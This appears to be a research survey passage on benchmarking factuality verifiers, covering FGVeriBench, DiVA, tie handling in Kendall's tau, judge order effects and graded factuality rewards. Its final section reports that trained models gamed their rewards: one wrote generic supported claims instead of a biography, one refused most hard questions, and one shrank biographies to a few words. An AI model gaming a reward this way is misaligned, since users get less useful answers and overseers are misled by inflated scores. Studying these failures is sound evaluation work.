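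Researchers who test automatic translation metrics have dealt with the problem of ties for years. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that an annual competition for such metrics had switched between versions of Kendall's tau, and that the choice of version could decide the ranking. One metric, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, gave both translations the same score in 69.6% of English–German pairs. It ranked first of 18 under tau-b and fifteenth under the version that counts ties as errors.

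Researchers usually drop items with undefined values from the average, so a metric can improve its result by tying on the hard ones. Deutsch and colleagues did this deliberately by rounding one metric's scores into a few buckets, which raised its average tau-b by a large margin. It also happened in the competition, where a metric called MaTESe beat one called Metric-X under tau-b. MaTESe's average covered only 773 source sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773, Metric-X did better, at 0.296 to 0.281.

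Their remedy has two parts. The first is a pairwise accuracy that counts a tie as correct if the human scores also tie:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{\text{both}}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where $T_{\text{both}}$ is the number of pairs tied in both sets of scores. This alone would disadvantage metrics with continuous scores, which almost never tie exactly. The second part, tie calibration, therefore treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than some amount $\epsilon$, and picks the $\epsilon$ that gives the highest accuracy. The GPT-4 metric came sixth under this method.

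Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's limits. The best $\epsilon$ for one dataset may not suit another with fewer ties. Ties also aren't transitive, since scores of 1 and 2 can tie, and 2 and 3 can tie, without 1 and 3 tying. Because many human scores tied, a metric that gave every translation the same score got 53.4% on English–German, not far below the best metric's 60.5%.

The remedy would do little for FGVeriBench unless its labels changed. No labels tie, so a predicted tie would never be correct, and the best $\epsilon$ would always be the smallest possible. A verifier that sensibly gave the two correct Colin Firth answers the same score would get no credit for that pair. It would do better on average by breaking ties at random.

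### The version behind FGVeriBench's results

Huang, Yang and Arase don't say which version of tau they used or how they handled ties, but one of their scores is consistent with there being no ties. The 203 questions from Natural Questions make 609 pairs, and the 1-to-10 scorer built on Qwen2.5 has a tau of 0.7570 on them. This is 461/609, the value that 535 correctly ordered pairs and 74 incorrectly ordered ones would give.

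Under tau-b, ties would usually produce a total that doesn't match any whole number of pairs. Under tau-a, an odd number of ties would make $C-D$ even, but 461 is odd. The scorer's results on four other datasets are also consistent with no ties, as is the TriviaQA result if one question is missing. Either something broke the ties before the calculation, or the formula counted them as errors.

The rule for ties matters because DiVA's continuous scores should almost never tie. On the same 203 questions, DiVA put 557 pairs in the right order, 22 more than the scorer. If 44 of the scorer's 74 errors were ties, breaking them at random would close the gap on average. For the same to happen on the other five datasets, more than four fifths of the scorer's errors would have to be ties. That is unlikely, so most of DiVA's lead over this scorer doesn't depend on the rule.

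The method of breaking ties can also affect the verifier's score. A program that leaves tied answers in their original order gives the verifier credit whenever the better answer happens to come first in the file. The released code should show how the researchers handled ties.

### Within each question or across all of them

FGVeriBench compares only answers to the same question. Many other evaluations pool all the answers and calculate one correlation between the verifier's scores and the reference scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) classifies measures by this distinction and has a third group for measures that compare one system's outputs across different inputs.

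Pooling mixes two abilities. A verifier's score for answer $i$ to question $q$ is the average score for that question plus a deviation:

$$s_{q,i} = \bar{s}_q + d_{q,i}$$

A pooled correlation rises if the verifier's average score for each question, $\bar{s}_q$, matches the average of the reference scores, but choosing the best answer to a question depends only on the deviations $d_{q,i}$.

Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores when pooled across prompts, but only 0.27 within prompts. This weaker correlation helps explain why GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain when picking one of the four responses. It chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

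Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Much of the pooled correlation therefore came from agreement about which prompts had good responses overall. Four other judges and a newer GPT-5 model, tested on 500 prompts, showed the same gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations. The newer model did much better, though, at 0.87 pooled and 0.70 within prompts.

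The translation competition included two deliberately limited metrics, one that uses only the source text and one that uses only a human reference translation. Neither uses the translation being scored, so both give every translation of a sentence the same score. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) ranked 26 metrics by pooled correlation in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. The two limited metrics came 13th and 15th, well ahead of BLEU, even though their correlation within sentences was zero.

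FGVeriBench avoids this problem, since a verifier can't gain anything by recognizing easy questions. Pooling its ranks across questions would make no sense. If the six answers in the table of DiVA's scores went into one list, there would be 12 pairs with different ranks, and DiVA would get one wrong because it scores Pluto above Rialto. If we ignore pairs with equal ranks, tau would fall from 1 to 0.83, although nobody decided that Rialto is a better answer than Pluto.

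But comparing answers to the same question doesn't guarantee a realistic test. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the captured gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2% with the same judge. FGVeriBench guarantees a spread of quality, which probably inflates its results in the same way.

Pooled measures are still useful when a system, such as an app that hides doubtful answers, needs one cutoff for all questions. These measures require absolute labels, which FGVeriBench has only in its binary version.

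DiIanni and Deutsch propose a compromise for datasets with numeric labels. Their measure pools the score differences between translations of the same sentence and correlates them with the differences in human scores. Unlike tau, it gives more weight to large differences than to small ones. It ranked two further rounds of human annotation first and second among the 2023 English–German metrics, while tie-aware accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

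### Sampling error

Results also vary with the questions that happen to be in the benchmark. If a verifier is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DiVA's Precision@1 on the 203 questions from Natural Questions is 84%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 89%. On the 154 questions from Musique, DiVA scored 80%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. A score of 84% on all 1,679 questions would have a standard error of 0.9 points.

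Calculating a standard error for tau takes more care because the three pairs from one question aren't independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple a standard error. For FGVeriBench, this means calculating tau for each question and using the question as the unit of analysis. DiVA got 52 pairs wrong on Natural Questions, and the standard error of its tau is between 0.020 and 0.033, depending on whether those errors are spread out or concentrated in a few questions.

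FGVeriBench's results tables omit standard errors, as is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Even a correct standard error doesn't account for wrong labels, a problem that adding more questions to the benchmark wouldn't fix.

To compare two verifiers on the same questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired analysis. The variance of the difference between verifiers A and B is

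$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

so the more often they succeed and fail on the same questions, the more precise the comparison.

On Natural Questions, DiVA put the best answer first 171 times and the 1-to-10 scorer 161 times, a difference of 4.9 points. Both verifiers answered the same questions, so the standard error of the difference depends on how many questions only one of them got right. If there were 10 such questions, all in DiVA's favor, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the lead would be convincing. If there were 30, split 20 to 10 in DiVA's favor, it would be 2.7 points and the lead would be uncertain. If the verifiers had answered separate sets of questions, it would be 3.8 points and the lead could easily be luck. The published totals don't show how many questions only one verifier got right, so judging the lead would require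 each verifier's result on every question.

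## How verifiers and judges perform

Verifiers differ in where they get their knowledge and how they give a verdict. A generative verifier is a language model that writes its verdict as text, such as "Answer 3 > Answer 1 > Answer 2". It can reason before giving a verdict and can use a search engine, but an off-the-shelf model has not been trained to make fine distinctions between answers. A discriminative verifier has an extra layer that converts the model's internal state into a score, which can take any value. This layer is easy to train on pairs of better and worse answers. But the verifier produces the score in one step without looking anything up, so it may score an answer by how plausible it sounds.

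Huang, Yang and Arase designed DiVA to combine the two, with a generative model for searching and a discriminative one for scoring. They compared it with four simpler verifiers built on the same two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B:

- a generative verifier that ranks the three answers from memory
- a search-using generative verifier that looks things up before ranking them
- a search-using scorer that looks things up and then writes a score from 1 to 10 for each answer
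- a discriminative verifier that scores each answer without searching

They also tested three existing fact-checkers: FActScore running on GPT-4, and MiniCheck and HHEM, which are small models that estimate whether a document supports a claim. They don't report which documents they gave MiniCheck and HHEM.

### From search to score

DiVA works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and all the answers, then sends out one search query at a time, either to Google or to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It stops when it decides that it has enough information.
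2. The same model compresses the search history into a list of useful facts and a short piece of reasoning. It does this separately for each answer.
3. A version of the model with a scoring layer reads the question, one answer and the compressed text for that answer, and outputs a number. Sorting the numbers gives the ranking.

DiVA ran four searches for the question about the bridge in Vivaldi's birthplace. The first two were for the opera's composer, on Wikipedia and then on Google. The third was for Vivaldi's birthplace, and the fourth, "famous bridge in Venice", returned the Rialto. The compressed text for the wrong answer, Ponte Vecchio, includes the statement that the Rialto is the most famous bridge in Venice but not that the Ponte Vecchio is in Florence, so the scoring layer had to detect the mismatch itself.

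For the question about the god of the underworld, the compressed text for "Hades" already includes a statement that the answer is incorrect, so the scoring layer needed to do less. The compression prompt also requires a verdict in the same three classes that the benchmark's judge used. In the printed examples, the text that reaches the scoring layer omits this verdict, but it can still be inferred from the reasoning.

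To train the scoring layer, Huang, Yang and Arase took questions from the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA and had an LLM judge label several answers to each. They sampled pairs of answers with different labels and had the judge confirm which was more factual. They then trained the layer to minimize the margin ranking loss described earlier, $L = \max(0,\; 0.1 - (f_+ - f_-))$, where $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the scores of the more and the less factual answer.

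DiVA scored "Dis Pater" 0.5409 and "Pluto" 0.4580, a gap of 0.0829. If these answers had been a training pair, the loss would have been 0.1 − 0.0829 = 0.0171, which would have pushed the scores slightly further apart. If the scores had been swapped, the loss would have been 0.1829.

### Results on FGVeriBench

These are the average results with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model for DiVA and the four simpler verifiers:

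| Verifier | Single-hop, Precision@1 | Single-hop, tau | Multi-hop, Precision@1 | Multi-hop, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 64.3% | 0.542 | 54.0% | 0.425 |
| MiniCheck with Flan-T5 | 64.6% | 0.563 | 51.5% | 0.457 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 71.3% | 0.646 | 58.0% | 0.505 |
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 72.6% | 0.674 | 71.5% | 0.623 |
| Generative | 71.0% | 0.608 | 56.4% | 0.383 |
| Discriminative | 72.2% | 0.604 | 62.5% | 0.433 |
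| Search-using scorer | 79.9% | 0.739 | 71.6% | 0.546 |
| Search-using generative | 80.0% | 0.741 | 65.7% | 0.543 |
| DiVA | 88.4% | 0.856 | 79.9% | 0.746 |

DiVA is well ahead on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, it orders about 87% of the pairs correctly, compared with 81% for FActScore and 77% for the generative verifier that uses search. It does about as well with Qwen3-4B as its base, with a tau of 0.829 on single-hop questions and 0.745 on multi-hop ones.

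On multi-hop questions, FActScore has a higher tau than any of the simpler 7B verifiers, even though false short answers tend to tie at zero under its method. FActScore uses GPT-4, a much larger model than the others, which probably compensates for the ties. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the study includes no newer large model, so DiVA's lead is weak evidence of how it would compare with a current frontier model that can search.

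The results tables contain at least two probable copying errors. MiniCheck with Flan-T5 has the same Precision@1 (56.99%) and tau (0.4740) on PopQA and HotpotQA. PopQA has 365 questions, and 208 right answers give 56.99%. HotpotQA has 287 questions, and no whole number of right answers gives that percentage (163 give 56.79% and 164 give 57.14%). The HotpotQA figures are therefore probably the copied ones, which makes this verifier's multi-hop average unreliable.

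The 7B and 4B versions of the search-using scorer also have identical figures on both TriviaQA and PopQA. Two different models are very unlikely to match on both measures over more than 700 questions, so at least one version's single-hop average is probably wrong. The tables don't show which. Neither error involves DiVA's figures.

DiVA also leads on the binary version of the benchmark. With the 7B model, its accuracy is 88.6% on TriviaQA and 71.0% on HotpotQA. The generative verifier that uses search gets 76.0% and 50.2%, and FActScore gets 60.0% and 61.9%.

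### What search and compression contribute

Search makes the largest difference. Averaged over single-hop and multi-hop questions, the 7B discriminative verifier has a tau of 0.519 without search, while DiVA reaches 0.743 with Wikipedia alone, 0.795 with Google alone and 0.801 with both. The 4B model follows the same order, with 0.469, 0.708, 0.771 and 0.787. The verifier without search also lacks the written reasoning that comes with a search, so the gain can't all be attributed to search.

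A Wikipedia copy from 2018 provides about four fifths of the 7B model's improvement. Several of the benchmark's source datasets were written from Wikipedia or Wikidata, so their facts should be easy to find there. Questions about recent events would probably show a wider gap between Wikipedia and Google. Google could also find pages that reprint old trivia questions with their answers, which would make verification look easier than it is.

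Removing compression hurts the 7B version much more than the 4B version:

| Base model and questions | Search-using generative | DiVA without compression | DiVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, single-hop | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.856 |
| 7B, multi-hop | 0.543 | 0.581 | 0.746 |
| 4B, single-hop | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| 4B, multi-hop | 0.586 | 0.710 | 0.745 |

Huang, Yang and Arase explain that compression removes irrelevant text. A simpler reason may be that the scoring layer was trained on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Each Google search returns ten snippets, so a few searches could exceed the limit and push useful evidence out of the input. This doesn't explain why the 4B version's performance drops so little, unless its search histories are shorter.

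The table also complicates the paper's main claim that a trained scoring layer beats a model that writes its verdict. The generative verifiers work from the full search history, so the fairest comparison for them is DiVA without compression. With the 7B model, full DiVA leads by 0.20 on multi-hop questions, but the version without compression leads by only about 0.04, so most of the lead depends on compression. With the 4B model, most of the lead remains without compression. The paper doesn't test the generative verifier on the compressed text, which would separate the effect of the scoring layer from that of compression.

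DiVA's scoring model doesn't seem to need to be large. Huang, Yang and Arase shrank it while keeping the 7B model for searching, and the results stayed fairly stable. Even the versions with small scoring models beat a 14B generative verifier that used search. Shrinking the search model didn't work, because smaller models couldn't search effectively. This suggests that finding the evidence is harder than judging an answer against it.

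### Whether the lead survives other labels

DiVA's training labels came from much the same process as the benchmark's, so some of its lead over the untrained generative verifiers may be unrelated to factuality.

DiVA's lead over the search-using generative verifier holds on datasets that didn't supply its training questions, which suggests that the lead doesn't come from learning the style of those questions. With the 7B model, DiVA's tau is higher by an average of 0.141 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and by 0.167 on the other four datasets. With the 4B model, the leads are 0.119 and 0.121. But the labels for all six datasets came from the same procedure, so this comparison can't show whether DiVA learned the judge's tendencies.

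A better test uses labels from somewhere else, such as FActScore's sets of three biographies, whose scores rest on human checks of individual facts. On these, Huang, Yang and Arase had the verifiers check each fact separately:

| Verifier | Precision@1 | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 60.6% | 0.450 |
| Search-using generative, 7B | 46.3% | 0.258 |
| DiVA, 7B | 59.8% | 0.384 |
| Search-using generative, 4B | 60.5% | 0.414 |
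| DiVA, 4B | 65.4% | 0.476 |

DiVA no longer has a large lead over FActScore. The 4B version is slightly ahead and the 7B version is behind. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 160 people, so either gap could be due to chance.

The comparison with FActScore doesn't prove that DiVA's lead on FGVeriBench came from imitating the judge, because FActScore was designed for biographies and DiVA wasn't. The search-using generative verifier is a fairer comparison, since neither dataset favors it. DiVA still beats it on biographies, by 0.125 with the 7B model and 0.062 with the 4B model. On FGVeriBench, the 7B and 4B models led by 0.114 and 0.082 on single-hop questions, and by 0.203 and 0.159 on multi-hop ones. The training therefore seems to teach DiVA something useful beyond imitating the judge, though its largest leads appear only where the labels are like those it was trained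 on.

DiVA may also be at a disadvantage on biographies. Scoring a biography requires combining DiVA's scores for separate facts, presumably by averaging them. Averaging works well only if a score of 0.4 means the same thing for a birthplace as for a job title, and the margin loss doesn't require that.

A newer verifier shows a similar pattern. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to check long answers by grouping related claims and searching only when unsure. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the correct labels when it wrote the training examples. The table gives the share of false claims that each verifier accepted and its macro-F1, which weights performance on true and false claims equally even when one kind is more common.

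| Verifier | VeriFastScore, macro-F1 | VeriFastScore, false claims accepted | FaStFact-Bench, macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench, false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 49.5 | 89.2% | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 64.8 | 56.6% | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| EAVer on Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer leads Opus 4.8 by 8.3 points on VeriFastScore, which is similar to EAVer's training data. Its lead is 1.8 points on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels from outside that data. Opus 4.8 had no search engine, so the comparison doesn't show that the small verifier would beat it under equal conditions. But training greatly improved the base model, Qwen3-8B, on both sets. Before training, it accepted nearly nine out of ten false claims.

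### Choosing one answer from sixteen

A verifier that orders three answers well should also help a model choose among its own attempts. To test this, Huang, Yang and Arase had two 8-billion-parameter Llama models answer each question 16 times and let a verifier choose one answer. The scores are token-level F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Bamboogle is a small set of multi-hop questions.

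| Model and selector | Natural Questions | Musique | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no selector | 23.8 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| with FActScore | 25.8 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| with DiVA, 7B | 24.4 | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| with DiVA, 4B | 26.1 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1, no selector | 19.2 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| with FActScore | 19.7 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| with DiVA, 7B | 22.2 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| with DiVA, 4B | 22.2 | 11.6 | 19.0 |

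DiVA improves all six results, by an average of about 3.6 points. FActScore raises the average by 1.2 points but makes two of the results worse. These are modest improvements for generating 16 times as many answers and running searches. They are hard to judge without knowing the best score possible from choosing among the 16 answers, because there may often have been no correct answer to choose.

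Token-level F1 also penalizes extra words, even correct ones. If the reference is "Jørn Utzon", then "Jørn Utzon" scores 100, but "Jørn Utzon designed Sydney Opera House" scores only 50, because two of its six words match. A verifier that ranks short answers higher could therefore raise F1 without making the answers more accurate. DiVA might do this, given that one of FGVeriBench's published examples ranks a wordy correct answer below a brief one.

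*FineVerify* (2026) presents another way to select answers, without training. It splits a question into smaller questions that a model can check, tests each candidate against all of them, and picks the one with the highest average score. This improved accuracy on four search benchmarks. The scores are graded, and a reader can see which checks an answer failed. But every check counts equally. For the Vivaldi question, the checks might be whether the answer names a famous bridge and whether it gives the right city. "Ponte Vecchio" would pass only the first and "Venice" only the second, so they would tie, although FGVeriBench ranks "Venice" higher.

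### One accurate answer in four

*RewardBench 2* tests selection directly. Its factuality section has 475 real user questions to chatbots, each with four answers, only one of which counts as accurate. The answers are mostly long, and the errors can be small. For example, one rejected answer about the difference between Test cricket and one-day cricket includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

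The labels rank only three of the six pairs among the four answers, because they don't rank the three inaccurate answers against each other. A verifier therefore gets no credit for preferring an answer with a small error to one with several fabricated claims, even though FGVeriBench was meant to test this ability.

The makers included deliberate errors as well as wrong answers from models' ordinary attempts, because the ordinary ones, though harder, would have left too few questions on their own. According to an appendix, they kept 213 sets from ordinary attempts and 269 with deliberate errors, a total of 482, not 475.

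The paper also describes its two-model filter in two ways. In the appendix, the second model picks the best of four answers, as described earlier. In the main text, the two models judge each answer separately, and an answer gets a label only if they agree. Under either version, an error that both models miss ends up in the benchmark as a correct answer.

If the appendix is right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already picked the labeled answer on every question that survived the filter, yet it scored only 73.3% when it was later tested as a judge. Tied ratings may explain part of the gap, because they earn only partial credit. The rest suggests that a different prompt was enough to change the model's judgments of many of the same answers.

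Model size is also a poor predictor of the other 2025 results. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.5%. A judge built on Qwen2.5-72B had the best score among the leading models, 87.2%.

The benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be for selection. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers on seven tasks, their average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results. Of the benchmark's six sections, factuality had the highest correlation. But the correlation was weaker for PopQA, the only one of the seven tasks that FGVeriBench also draws on. Skill at spotting errors in long answers may not transfer fully to short ones.

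### The order of the answers

A judge that sees several answers at once can be swayed by which comes first. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, measured this on 300 of the RewardBench 2 factuality questions. Their method, PCFJudge, shows the same four answers to the same judge in seven different orders and combines the results:

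$$C = 0.50\,\bar{s} + 0.25\,B + 0.20\,V + 0.05\,U$$

Each part runs from 0 to 100. Here $\bar{s}$ is the answer's average score, $B$ reflects its average rank, $V$ is how often it came first, and $U$ is how often the judge credited it with sensible caution. The answer with the highest $C$ wins.

GPT-5.4 picked the right answer on 86.00% of the questions with one order and 91.33% with PCFJudge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 86.33% to 89.67%. But these final figures average three full runs, so they use 21 calls per question instead of one. The single-run results are a fairer guide to what seven orders achieve:

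| Judge and method | 3 calls | 5 calls | 7 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, same order repeated | 86.67% | 85.67% | 86.00% |
| GPT-5.4, different orders | 89.33% | 88.67% | 89.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same order repeated | 86.00% | 87.00% | 86.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, different orders | 87.00% | 87.67% | 88.00% |

Asking again with the answers in the same order has almost no effect, so the gain comes from changing the order rather than from asking more often. The weights in the formula hardly matter, since counting only how often each answer came first gives 89.00% for GPT-5.4 and 88.33% for Claude. The evidence of a gain is fairly strong for GPT-5.4, because the final method corrected 21 of its choices and made 5 correct ones wrong. For Claude, it corrected 17 and made 7 wrong, which could be chance.

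Most of the judge's errors do not depend on the order of the answers. If GPT-5.4 were right 86% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote of seven judgments would be right about 99% of the time. The actual figure is 89%, so the judge usually makes the same mistake whatever the order. Some of these apparent mistakes may instead be errors in the labels, because older models supplied them.

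Order effects could matter for FGVeriBench too. The generative verifiers tested on it rank all three answers in one prompt, and Huang, Yang and Arase don't mention averaging over orders. DiVA's scoring layer scores one answer at a time, which protects its final step from order effects. Averaging the generative verifiers' results over all six orders would be easy and might narrow DiVA's lead by a few points.

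Newer judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers, but it still affects them. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) reversed the two answers in 1,850 pairs for a range of language models, and GPT-6 Astra was the most stable. JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities and no text, changed its verdict on 95 pairs, about 5%. Only three of those changes came with a confidence of 90% or more, so a benchmark maker could save money by reversing the answers only when the judge is unsure.

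The same study supports the idea that finding evidence is the hard part. When the judges received the relevant evidence with each HaluEval answer, JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments, and GPT-6 Astra costs about $12. On prose with no reference to check against, every language model that Li, Miao and colleagues tested still gave confident judgments but did little better than guessing.

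### Graded scores as training rewards

FGVeriBench's makers hope fine-grained scores will also improve training, but they leave this for future work. Other researchers have already trained models on graded factuality scores, with disappointing results.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods and applied them all to one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how the trained models did on TruthfulQA and on writing biographies. The last column is the average share of claims that web searches supported.

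| Method | What the training rewards | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | the response with the larger share of supported claims | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | responses and sentences with better-supported claims | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | correct answers, and to a lesser degree refusals | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
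| FactGRPO | supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | answers that fit what the model seems to know | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

None of the methods made the model substantially more factual. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims only because its biographies shrank to about three words. The only other significant improvement was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 on a biography score that combines accuracy and coverage after removing irrelevant claims.

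The rewards explain much of this. FactGRPO's main reward term is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in a response and $S$ is the number that evidence supports. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it didn't know him and then described what garden designers do. The response earned 0.93, the value for 13 supported claims out of 13. The untrained model's average biography, with 12 supported claims out of 27.6, would earn about 0.42. A relevance bonus of at most 0.1 can't make up the difference, and a second training run that included the bonus did no better.

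KnowRL's reward has a different weakness in that it encourages refusals on hard questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1, and a wrong answer −1. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points on average, so refusing earns more whenever $p$ is below two thirds, as it nearly always is on hard questions. The published KnowRL model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure excludes refusals.

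These failures don't rule out graded rewards. Amatya and colleagues used an 8B model, trained only a small set of added weights, and ran each method once. Their FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the original training steps. FLAME learns from pairs ordered by factuality, which makes it the closest to FGVeriBench's intended use. It did better in its original setup with a 70B model, scoring 2.6 points higher on biographies than ordinary preference training. That was about half of the published gain, and the model became less helpful.

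The gains are also hard to measure. Among the models that wrote long biographies, checking claims against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points, more than any training method changed it.

A verifier that scores well on a benchmark may still work poorly as a reward for training. In experiments for *RewardBench 2*, a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised a language model's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.2. Another reward model scored 72.9 but raised the average only to 54.5, apparently because it was built on a different version of the underlying model. DiVA's results on FGVeriBench are therefore weak evidence that its scores would make a good reward.

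Graded scores would also have to outperform binary true-or-false labels, which may be enough for much of the work. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used only binary labels in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair when only the rejected one was true, and gave extra weight to pairs with one true and one false response. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%.

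That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results. One of the seven models tested, Gemma-2-2B, got worse, going from 9.8% to 11.6%. But Qwen2.5-14B also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which GPT-4o-mini doesn't grade.

When both responses in a pair are false, Chaduvula and colleagues keep the original preference, which may reflect style more than accuracy. Ranked labels could help with these pairs by teaching the model to prefer "1868" to the story about Harold Pym. To measure how much they help, the same model could be trained twice on the same pairs, once with binary labels and once with ranked ones.
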